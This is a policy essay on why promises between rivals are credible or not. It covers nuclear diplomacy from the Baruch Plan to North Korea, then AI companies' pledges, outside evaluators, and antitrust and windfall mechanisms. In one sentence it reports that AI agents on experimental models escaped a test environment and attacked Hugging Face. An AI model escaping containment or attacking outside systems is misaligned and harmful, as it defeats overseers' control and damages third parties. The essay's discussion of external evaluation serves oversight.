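If breaking a promise to one rival makes others less trusting, later targets should cite the broken promise and become harder to persuade. North Korea has often cited such cases. In April 2003 its foreign ministry said the war in Iraq had shown that disarmament through inspections invites an attack. In March 2011, days after the bombing of Libya began, the ministry described the American offers of security and better relations as a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. State media again cited the fates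 of Saddam and Qaddafi after North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016.

In 2018, Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament. Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, replied that her country had made heavy sacrifices to build its forces so that it would not follow Libya's path.

The 2011 intervention in Libya cannot be the original reason North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, because North Korea had already tested them in 2006 and 2009. A government that had already decided to keep its weapons would welcome an example that made American dishonesty look like the reason. North Korea may also have political reasons to cite Libya rather than Ukraine. Ukraine is a closer parallel in some ways, because it gave up warheads and Russia, which had promised to respect its borders, then invaded it. But North Korean troops have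 since fought for Russia.

Libya's fate did not stop North Korea from bargaining either. A month after the quarrel over the "Libya model", Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore and committed to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. In 2019 he offered to dismantle the country's main nuclear complex in return for relief from many sanctions. He may never have intended to give up his existing weapons, but he was willing to consider an exchange that depended partly on an American promise.

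The reply that such statements only justify earlier decisions is therefore persuasive about why North Korea built the bomb. It is less persuasive about why North Korea has kept it, since a government can have one reason for starting a programme and an additional reason for continuing it. Even a convenient argument can have effects, because a North Korean official who favoured disarmament would have to explain why the country would not end up like Libya.

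Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also pointed to Libya in March 2011, saying that Qaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and given it to the West. Four years later he allowed his government to accept the nuclear deal. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, concludes that determined diplomacy overcame the damage to America's reputation. But he thinks reputation became decisive again after the United States broke the deal, when Iran refused a new one because it expected Washington to cheat.

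Both countries could have learned the same lesson from Libya and still made different choices. Suppose that a promised deal is worth 40 to each, as in the first game model, and that a betrayed government is left with nothing. A state without nuclear weapons expects 12 from defiance, so it will accept the deal if it puts the chance that the promise will be kept at 0.3 or more. A state that already has them expects 30, so its threshold is 0.75. If Libya's fate lowered both states' estimates of that chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the first would still accept and the second would still refuse. The betrayal would change a state's decision only if its threshold lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

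Pauly supports South Korea's plan to seek a freeze on North Korea's arsenal, and would set aside talk of denuclearisation for now. He argues that threatening to punish North Korea unless it disarms weakens the assurance that it will be safe as long as it does not attack. A state that freezes its arsenal can see whether the other side keeps its word, and can still defend itself if the other side does not.

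### What a few linked cases can establish

The United States made promises in all five cases, and each target could watch what happened to the others. Qaddafi was thinking about Saddam when he asked for assurances, and Khamenei had seen what happened to Qaddafi. Studying whether reputations spread requires such links, but they also make the five cases much weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Other things also changed between cases, including the government in Washington and the progress of each nuclear programme.

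The record of broken promises is also selective, because a promise can be broken only after a state has accepted it. The known betrayals come from states that had some trust in the promise or little choice. When a state refused because it expected betrayal, the only evidence is often a failed negotiation, which could equally have failed over the terms. Counting broken promises would therefore tell us little about how many deals distrust has prevented.

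Iran's acceptance of a deal in 2015 is enough to refute the claim that one notorious betrayal makes all later promises worthless. Saddam's recordings show that a leader can expect punishment, believe the threat and still defy it. Estimating how much Libya's experience reduced trust would require comparable private records from before and after 2011. The most useful would be North Korean records from the months around Qaddafi's fall in which officials discussed an offer they had not yet decided to refuse.

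## Offers by leading states to share a contested technology

The United States offered to share atomic energy with the Soviet Union in 1946 and missile defence in the 1980s, whereas governments pressed Iraq, Libya and Iran to abandon a technology. The Soviet Union rejected both offers. Two people from the AI industry made similar proposals in 2024. Under all four proposals, the stronger side would deliver the most valuable part of its promise last.

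### The order of steps in the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had perhaps nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that America was willing to give them up. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production and inspect the rest.

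Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and give the authority its full know-how only after states had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violators. Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, quoted this passage in a cable to his prime minister (*312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*). Baruch added that the offer was subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could still have refused.

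Other governments would have received some American information sooner. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the official study behind the plan, described disclosing the information in at least four stages. The first would have come while the UN was still discussing the plan, so that governments could judge whether it would work. But the study assured American readers that the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the effort collapsed during the transition.

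The Soviet Union would have been worse off after such a collapse. By then it would have let foreigners survey its uranium, admitted inspectors and put its atomic project under the authority. American planners could have learned where Soviet mines and factories were while the United States still had bombs to drop on them. The United States would also have had a large say in whether the controls were working well enough for it to begin disarming. Soviet delegates later complained that the plan postponed everything essential. Baruch had said in his speech that a country needs more than words before it gives up a winning weapon, and Soviet leaders could have made the same argument about giving up the chance to build one.

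Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith's *501.BC Atomic/6–2246* (1946), a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, reports that Gromyko wanted an agreement to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and destroy existing stocks. He allowed three months for the destruction and left the system of control for later. The United States would then have taken the risk, because everyone knew it had bombs to destroy, but without inspectors it could not have found out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

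The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about enforcement. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto its punishment for a violation. According to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the new body would not have been subordinate to the Security Council and would have decided by majority vote, and the United States had the majority. Gromyko rejected the plan on 24 July. A veto would have let the Soviet Union escape punishment for cheating, but removing it would have left a majority friendly to Washington to judge both countries' conduct.

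The official study proposed a different safeguard, which was to spread the authority's plants among many countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants too. This would have given the Soviet Union something to fall back on if the arrangement broke down. But a plant takes time to produce material for a bomb, and until the final step only the United States would have had bombs ready to use. Even after destroying them, it would have had the people who knew how to make more.

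The Soviet Union might also have refused an offer with a better sequence of steps. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

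The Soviet Union was also likely to catch up soon. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American programme's scientific leaders, thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A rival that expects to catch up so soon has less reason to give up its programme in return for a promise, however the leader orders the steps of the deal.

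American conduct during the talks did not help the offer's credibility. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, one the day after Gromyko rejected the plan. Truman wrote to Baruch the same month that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. In December the commission approved the plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

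### Gorbachev's answer to Reagan

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced research into a defence that would shoot down ballistic missiles in flight, partly from space. The research programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike. Reagan promised to share the defence, which would have removed this danger if the Soviet Union could have relied on his promise.

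Reagan repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. According to the American record of the talks, Gorbachev repeatedly asked why Reagan would not believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that nobody could tell the American people to rely on personal faith instead of a sound defence. Yet he was asking Gorbachev to take the promise to share SDI on the same kind of faith. Gorbachev then questioned that promise, pointing out that the United States kept its most advanced technology even from its allies.

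Reagan also suggested that experts from each country visit the other's laboratories. Gorbachev was willing to open Soviet laboratories to verify a ban on space weapons, but not to help supervise the development of such weapons. Visits could have shown him what American scientists were working on, but not whether a later president would hand over the results.

In July 1986 Reagan put the offer into a letter. A side that wanted to deploy a defence would have to propose a plan for sharing it and for eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two governments had not agreed after two years, either could deploy anyway on six months' notice. The United States could therefore have met its obligation by proposing terms that the Soviet Union was certain to refuse.

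The leaders met again in Reykjavik that October. In the American record of their second session, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Gorbachev says he cannot take the idea of sharing seriously because the United States will not share oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy machinery. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, published soon afterwards, quotes him as telling Reagan, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us."

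He argued from reputation, citing a record of withholding small things rather than of breaking promises. The argument is fairly persuasive, since a government that restricts drilling equipment because it might strengthen an enemy has even more reason to restrict a missile defence. Sharing a defence also shows the other side how to defeat it, so the American military would have had good grounds to object when the time came to share it.

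The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reports that both sides were ready to keep to the existing treaty on missile defences for ten years but disagreed about testing. The Soviet Union wanted to confine research to the laboratory during that time, while the United States wanted to develop and test a defence but not deploy it. The leaders were also discussing deep cuts in nuclear missiles, so Gorbachev would have been giving up missiles while the Americans improved their defence. The United States would have shared the technology after the ten years, but Reagan was due to leave office in a little over two.

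An offer to share could have included steps that Gorbachev could check along the way. The United States could have sold him the oil equipment he mentioned, which would have been quick and easy but would have revealed little about its willingness to share a weapon. Joint research from the start would have been more informative, since Soviet scientists would have gained knowledge that no later president could take back. Reagan could also have agreed to no tests outside the laboratory until a sharing arrangement was working, which would have made a large difference to Gorbachev. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later argued that this limit would have done little harm to research at such an early stage.

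The National Security Archive (2006), which published American and Soviet records of the summit, concluded that a deal to abolish nuclear weapons would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had developed. Fourteen months after the summit, the two governments signed a narrower treaty to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other's missiles being destroyed. The treaty contained no promise to share anything, and Gorbachev had stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for it, so he could sign even though he still had no reason to believe Reagan's promise to share SDI.

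### Sharing AI from a position of strength

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente" strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, moving quickly and denying its adversaries chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually do best to accept the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

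A hesitant rival could watch how the coalition treated countries that joined earlier. If the coalition cut off their medicines or computing power after a quarrel, the rival would expect the same treatment. But the coalition would have an added reason to treat early members well, because it would still be trying to win over the rest. The last adversary to join would face the last-period problem, since the coalition would have nobody left to win over.

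China's leaders would also want to know whether they could stay in power. Amodei offered benefits in exchange for support for democracy, and wrote that success might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War. But 1991 was also the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. A Chinese official who read the essay could reasonably conclude that the coalition might share its medicines with China and still hope for the end of Communist rule.

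Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied later that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that outperforms people at everything, and that a country racing to build it would probably lose control before learning how. He wrote that in an American race with China, "the only winners will be machines". He wanted each country to build controllable tools instead, and to set safety standards for its own AI companies as it does for other dangerous industries. Tegmark thinks both governments would do this out of self-interest, since neither wants to lose control.

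If Tegmark is right, the coalition will be unable to keep its promise. The dispute depends on whether researchers can solve the control problem during a race, and on whether China would hold back if the United States did. A supporter of the coalition might accept Tegmark's account of the danger and still want a lead, to allow time for precautions. Solving the control problem would meet Tegmark's objection but would not reassure Beijing, because a coalition in full control of its AI could do more harm to a rival that had stopped competing.

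Tegmark also reported that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". These remarks do not show what Amodei intended, but a rival has to consider everyone who might run the coalition, including people who talk this way.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his proposal four months before Amodei's, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States should make China an offer once it was clear that America would win decisively. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules for its safe use. Aschenbrenner thought China would agree because it would know it could not win. He also thought the offer would help avoid a desperate attempt to sabotage the American programme.

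Unlike Amodei, he explicitly promised clemency. The offer would come when China had little hope of winning, which makes yielding more attractive. But the United States would then have the least to lose by breaking its promise, which makes the promise harder to believe. The most dangerous period might also come earlier, while China still thought it could stop the American programme by force. An offer could prevent an attack then only if China expected and trusted it before anyone had made it.

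### How China has responded

Neither essay was an offer from a government, so Beijing did not have to accept or refuse. Its stated policy already opposed the kind of coalition Amodei described. In October 2023 it issued a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed forming exclusive groups along ideological lines to obstruct other countries' AI. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. China is making its own promise to cooperate with many of the countries that Amodei's coalition would try to win over.

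Chinese negotiators have responded to American proposals much as Gorbachev did. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the first official talks on AI risk, in Switzerland in 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

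Sullivan was describing the other side's thinking, and Chinese officials had reasons to change the subject to export controls whether or not they feared a trap. Still, their complaint is hard for an American negotiator to answer, because a government that restricts chip sales today would have to explain why it will share something much more powerful after it has won.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

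The United States and China reached a small agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks then lapsed until 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations.

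At a summit in Washington later that week, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions sharing technology.

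Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments might use the channel when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Each would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. According to VOA, experts do not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

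Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave the dialogue a slightly wider purpose in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi made a more general call for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. VOA's *US, China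 leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

None of this is a promise about how a winner would treat a loser. The incident channel could prevent a war that started with an accident or a misunderstanding. The agreement on human control, if both sides keep it, would stop an AI system from starting a major operation by itself, but a president with a decisive strategic advantage could still order one. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies should keep their lead.

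The nearest thing to an assurance was Trump's remark to Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The remark was friendly, but Trump has two years left in office, and it does not cover what happens after either man leaves power.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China's commerce ministry called this a violation of understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. A researcher at the ministry said American agencies have "different practices". On 24 November, China nonetheless extended its suspension of export curbs on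 several minerals. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the two presidents planned to meet again in December.

### What the weaker side would have after a betrayal

The terms of the four offers differ most in what they would leave the weaker side if the stronger one broke its word:

| Offer | Who moves first | What the weaker side can check | What it keeps if the promise fails |
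|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Soviet Union accepts controls before the United States destroys its bombs | Whether the United States has destroyed its bombs, but only at the end | Any American information it has received and any plants on its soil |
| Reagan's offer | Both sides cut missiles while the United States develops its defence | The missile cuts, but not the later sharing | Its remaining missiles and the ability to build more |
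| Amodei's coalition | The rival stops competing after the coalition has gained a lead | How the coalition treats countries that joined earlier | Whatever medicines and know-how it has received |
| Aschenbrenner's offer | China accepts limits after the United States has all but won | Whether benefits arrive, but not whether noninterference will last | Its nuclear arsenal, if this still deters an attack |

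A leader could improve any of these offers by delivering part of the promised share as soon as the rival yields. In the first game model, a rival that expected 20 from fighting needed to be 50 per cent sure of receiving terms worth 40. If the leader hands over 10 of the 40 at once, in a form it cannot take back, the rival needs to be only 33 per cent sure of getting the rest. If the leader hands over 20 at once, the rival does no worse by yielding even if it expects nothing more.

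This works only for deliveries that last. A government can end access to chips in a foreign data centre by changing its rules. The Institute for Progress, cited by The Straits Times, estimated that before the November restrictions China was on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. Chips installed in China are harder to cut off, though their owners may later need spare parts or newer chips. If China received a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it would keep them whatever Washington later decided.

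Chinese buyers may already distrust American supply. Bessent said they had placed few orders for the H200, the best American chip they can buy under licence, while China builds its own supply. Distrust would explain the few orders, but so would a wish to support Chinese chipmakers. Bessent also has an interest in saying that China is many years behind.

Sharing technology that cannot be taken back is also risky for the leader, because the rival may accept it and go on competing. Amodei compared his plan to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, and both countries had intended their contributions for peaceful use. A leader in AI may therefore prefer to rent out access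 that it can withdraw, although its rival has the most reason to distrust that kind of sharing.

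## What AI developers have promised their rivals, and what could bind them

Leading AI companies have made many promises to the public about safety but very few to one another. The main exception is OpenAI's 2018 charter for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

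In the offers between governments, the leader promised to treat its rival well if the rival yielded. In the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to yield to a rival and asked for nothing in return. It needed no assurance of good treatment because the clause covers only a project whose values OpenAI already trusts.

If rivals believed the clause, it could make the race safer long before anyone invoked it. By the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader could take more precautions if it expected OpenAI to drop out, but would have to keep up its pace if it doubted this.

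### How much the wording requires

OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is value-aligned and safety-conscious. A company that is losing a race has a motive to find fault with the leader, and it could find real faults. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI could use that judgement to disqualify any rival, although the same judgement would disqualify OpenAI.

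"Close" is also open to argument, because the two-year trigger is only a suggestion and depends on a forecast. If OpenAI gave a rival a 70 per cent chance of success within two years and itself a 65 per cent chance, the suggested trigger would be met, but OpenAI could reply that it might still finish first.

"Assist" could mean handing over researchers, chips and model weights, or only sharing a few safety techniques. OpenAI might stop training new models and still compete for customers with the old ones. The leading developer would also have to consent to any case-by-case agreement, and it may not want its competitor's help.

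In March 2026 critics argued that the trigger had been met and that OpenAI should stand aside. They are right only if AGI was more likely than not within two years, another project was closer to it than OpenAI, and that project was careful enough to qualify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since supported the first condition. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. But he was predicting that OpenAI itself would succeed, which counts against the second condition. The critics have a fair point about consistency, since a company that thinks AGI is near should be able to explain what would make it stop. OpenAI's conduct is harder to call a breach, because the wording gives the company so many ways to deny that the trigger has been met.

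### From governing document to web page

The clause once had more legal weight. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out that the operating agreement of OpenAI's business put its duty to the mission and the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure that gave the company good incentives.

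In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change on 20 conditions. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that one condition required the new company to adopt the charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition found that this requirement was missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding.

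In its 2026 checklist, the coalition describes the condition as a duty to publish the charter and rates OpenAI compliant because the page is still online. If publication is enough, OpenAI can comply without intending to stand aside.

On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles*. They do not include the promise to stand aside. In the passage closest to that promise, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which companies could do while remaining competitors.

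Altman's first principle, to resist the concentration of power in a few hands, conflicts with the stop-and-assist clause, because helping the front-runner would let one project pull further ahead. Euronews (2026) quotes a blog post from the same month in which he compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the only solution is for "no one to have the ring". The risk of concentrated power is a serious objection to stop-and-assist, since a second strong developer could limit what the winner can do to everyone else, but it is also a convenient objection for a company that wants to keep competing.

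Euronews reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman had omitted the clause without revoking it. He promised that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change, but he did not explain the omission. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles, while the charter page still contained the clause. It was still there in September, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its upcoming first annual report on its mission and to explain there how it was preparing to keep it. So OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, but a rival has little reason to rely on it.

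If a rival pulled ahead, much would depend on how OpenAI's directors classified the decision whether to help it. Under the 2025 conditions, they must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but may also weigh shareholders' interests in others. OpenAI has not published how it separates the two kinds of decision. A safety committee of its nonprofit foundation can halt a model's release, and the committee's chair has testified that it formally requested delays twice. Giving research to a competitor differs from halting a release, and the directors could treat it as a commercial decision.

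Few of the foundation's directors are free of commercial duties. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, puts the foundation's stake in the company at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at 27. The shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. On those figures, if the foundation opposed a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. Investors might reach that level of agreement if the board proposed to give up the race.

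### Pledges that depend on competitors

Anthropic's best-known commitment, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone while others are level with it, a less careful one may take its place. But the race models suggest that precautions are most likely to suffer when the race is close, which is when the new rule lets Anthropic continue. If two level competitors both followed the rule, neither would have to pause, even if each was willing to pause if the other did.

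In principle, the two companies' promises could work together. If OpenAI stood aside for Anthropic, Anthropic's lead over its remaining rivals might be large enough to meet the condition in its own promise, and it could then take the time that OpenAI's clause was meant to provide. But in a close race, both companies can say that the conditions are not met, and each judges for itself how far ahead or behind it is.

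A pledge made in September 2026 has gone further in practice. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, examine how it trained its models, and report incidents. Amodei regarded this as the key step in verifying any agreement about the pace of AI development. Anthropic committed to providing this access without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

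Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. In the past, evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests on a finished model could not have caught the attack, because it happened much earlier in development.

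Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within about a month. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is a doubtful fit for Anthropic's own criteria, which are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation.

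On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI has so far kept its promise under the accord but not Altman's more demanding one.

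Three dismissals in October may also make OpenAI's employees wary of evaluators. OpenAI said the three people had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

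Even so, both companies acted on this pledge within about two months, while OpenAI has taken no known step towards stop-and-assist in eight years. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because nobody has shown that the stop-and-assist trigger was met. Stop-and-assist also requires much more of a company than admitting evaluators, which slows it down very little and loses it even less ground if its rival admits them too.

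### Contracts between competitors

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission, despite their quite different legal structures. If that is right, a company will keep an expensive promise to a rival only if someone outside the company can force it to.

The rival is the obvious party to enforce the promise. OpenAI and another developer could sign a contract that defined "close", named an arbiter to decide when the moment had come, and listed what OpenAI would hand over. The other developer could then sue if OpenAI broke the contract. Courts are reluctant to order people to work for a competitor, so the usual remedy would be money. Under the promise-keeping condition, the damages would have to match what OpenAI hoped to gain by staying in the race for it to keep its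 promise, unless it also feared for its reputation.

The parties to a contract can also agree to change it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could decline to sell AGI if that was best for humanity. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring ended the exclusion. The public, which had the most to lose from this change, was not a party to the contract.

Competition law is a bigger obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare promise between competitors to stay out of each other's market as illegal without asking whether it did any harm. Companies can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. Courts would not enforce the promise either.

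AI developers who agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

Antitrust law treats the two halves of stop-and-assist differently. A company that decides on its own to stop racing breaks no rule against agreements, but assisting the leader requires a deal. Courts judge joint research more leniently than a bare promise not to compete, but regulators might treat a transfer of OpenAI's models and staff as a merger of two leading competitors. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating that it does not intend to challenge their plan. Customers could still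 sue, so firm protection would have to come from Congress.

### Owning part of the rival

Companies could instead buy shares in one another. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100 and each owns 20 per cent of the other. The winner keeps 80 and the loser gets 20. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams that know nothing about capabilities and the same μ as before, these shareholdings would cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 33 per cent.

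A shareholding is more credible than a promise to share, because the winner would have to act to take away the loser's stake. If the winner moved its best technology into another company or issued itself new shares cheaply, the loser could sue, and a court could reverse the transaction or award compensation. But shares protect only the loser's financial interests, and a winner could pay every dividend and still use its AI against the loser's country.

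Some AI developers hold a stake in a rival, but the rival usually has no similar stake in them. Microsoft develops its own AI models and would profit from OpenAI's success, but OpenAI would gain nothing comparable from Microsoft's. Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights or board seats.

American law forbids buying shares in another company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It exempts purchases made purely as an investment, and it generally bars anyone from serving on the boards of two competitors. The companies would be buying these shares to race less hard, which is the effect regulators look for. Their best argument would be that they meant to compete less on speed but just as hard on price and quality, though a regulator might doubt that they could do both.

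### Sharing extreme profits

In 2020 researchers at Oxford proposed a Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of any profits so large that no company has ever earned them. Suppose a company pledges a fifth of its yearly profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output is $100 trillion and the company makes a profit of $2 trillion, it owes $200 billion. Signing costs almost nothing now because no company is close to the threshold, so shareholders may accept it.

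The money would go to the public, not the losing company, so the pledge would mainly calm races between developers whose leaders care who benefits from AI, or between countries whose citizens would receive some of the money. A company could make the pledge enforceable by signing a contract with a charity or trust, which could sue for any unpaid amount. A company that cheated would then lose what it had hoped to gain, plus its legal costs, provided courts could still collect from a firm with profits on the scale of a large country's output.

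A company can also avoid paying on a pledge based on profit by spending what it earns. Lévesque cites a filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A much larger company could likewise spend all its income on research and computing power, and might gain great influence without ever owing anything.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was the closest a leading developer had come to a Windfall Clause, since everything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. According to Gioino, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured into a company whose investors could own uncapped shares. The restructuring replaced the cap with the foundation's 26 per cent stake and a right to more shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15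 years. Not For Private Gain could not judge whether this was a fair exchange, because OpenAI had not disclosed the full terms of either the cap or the new right. It warned that the tenfold condition gives the foundation a reason to favour speed.

The cap disappeared before it produced any money for the public. This suggests that a windfall pledge is most vulnerable while the company still needs investors, years before the profits arrive. The pledge would be safer if the recipient had to consent to any change and did not share directors with the company.

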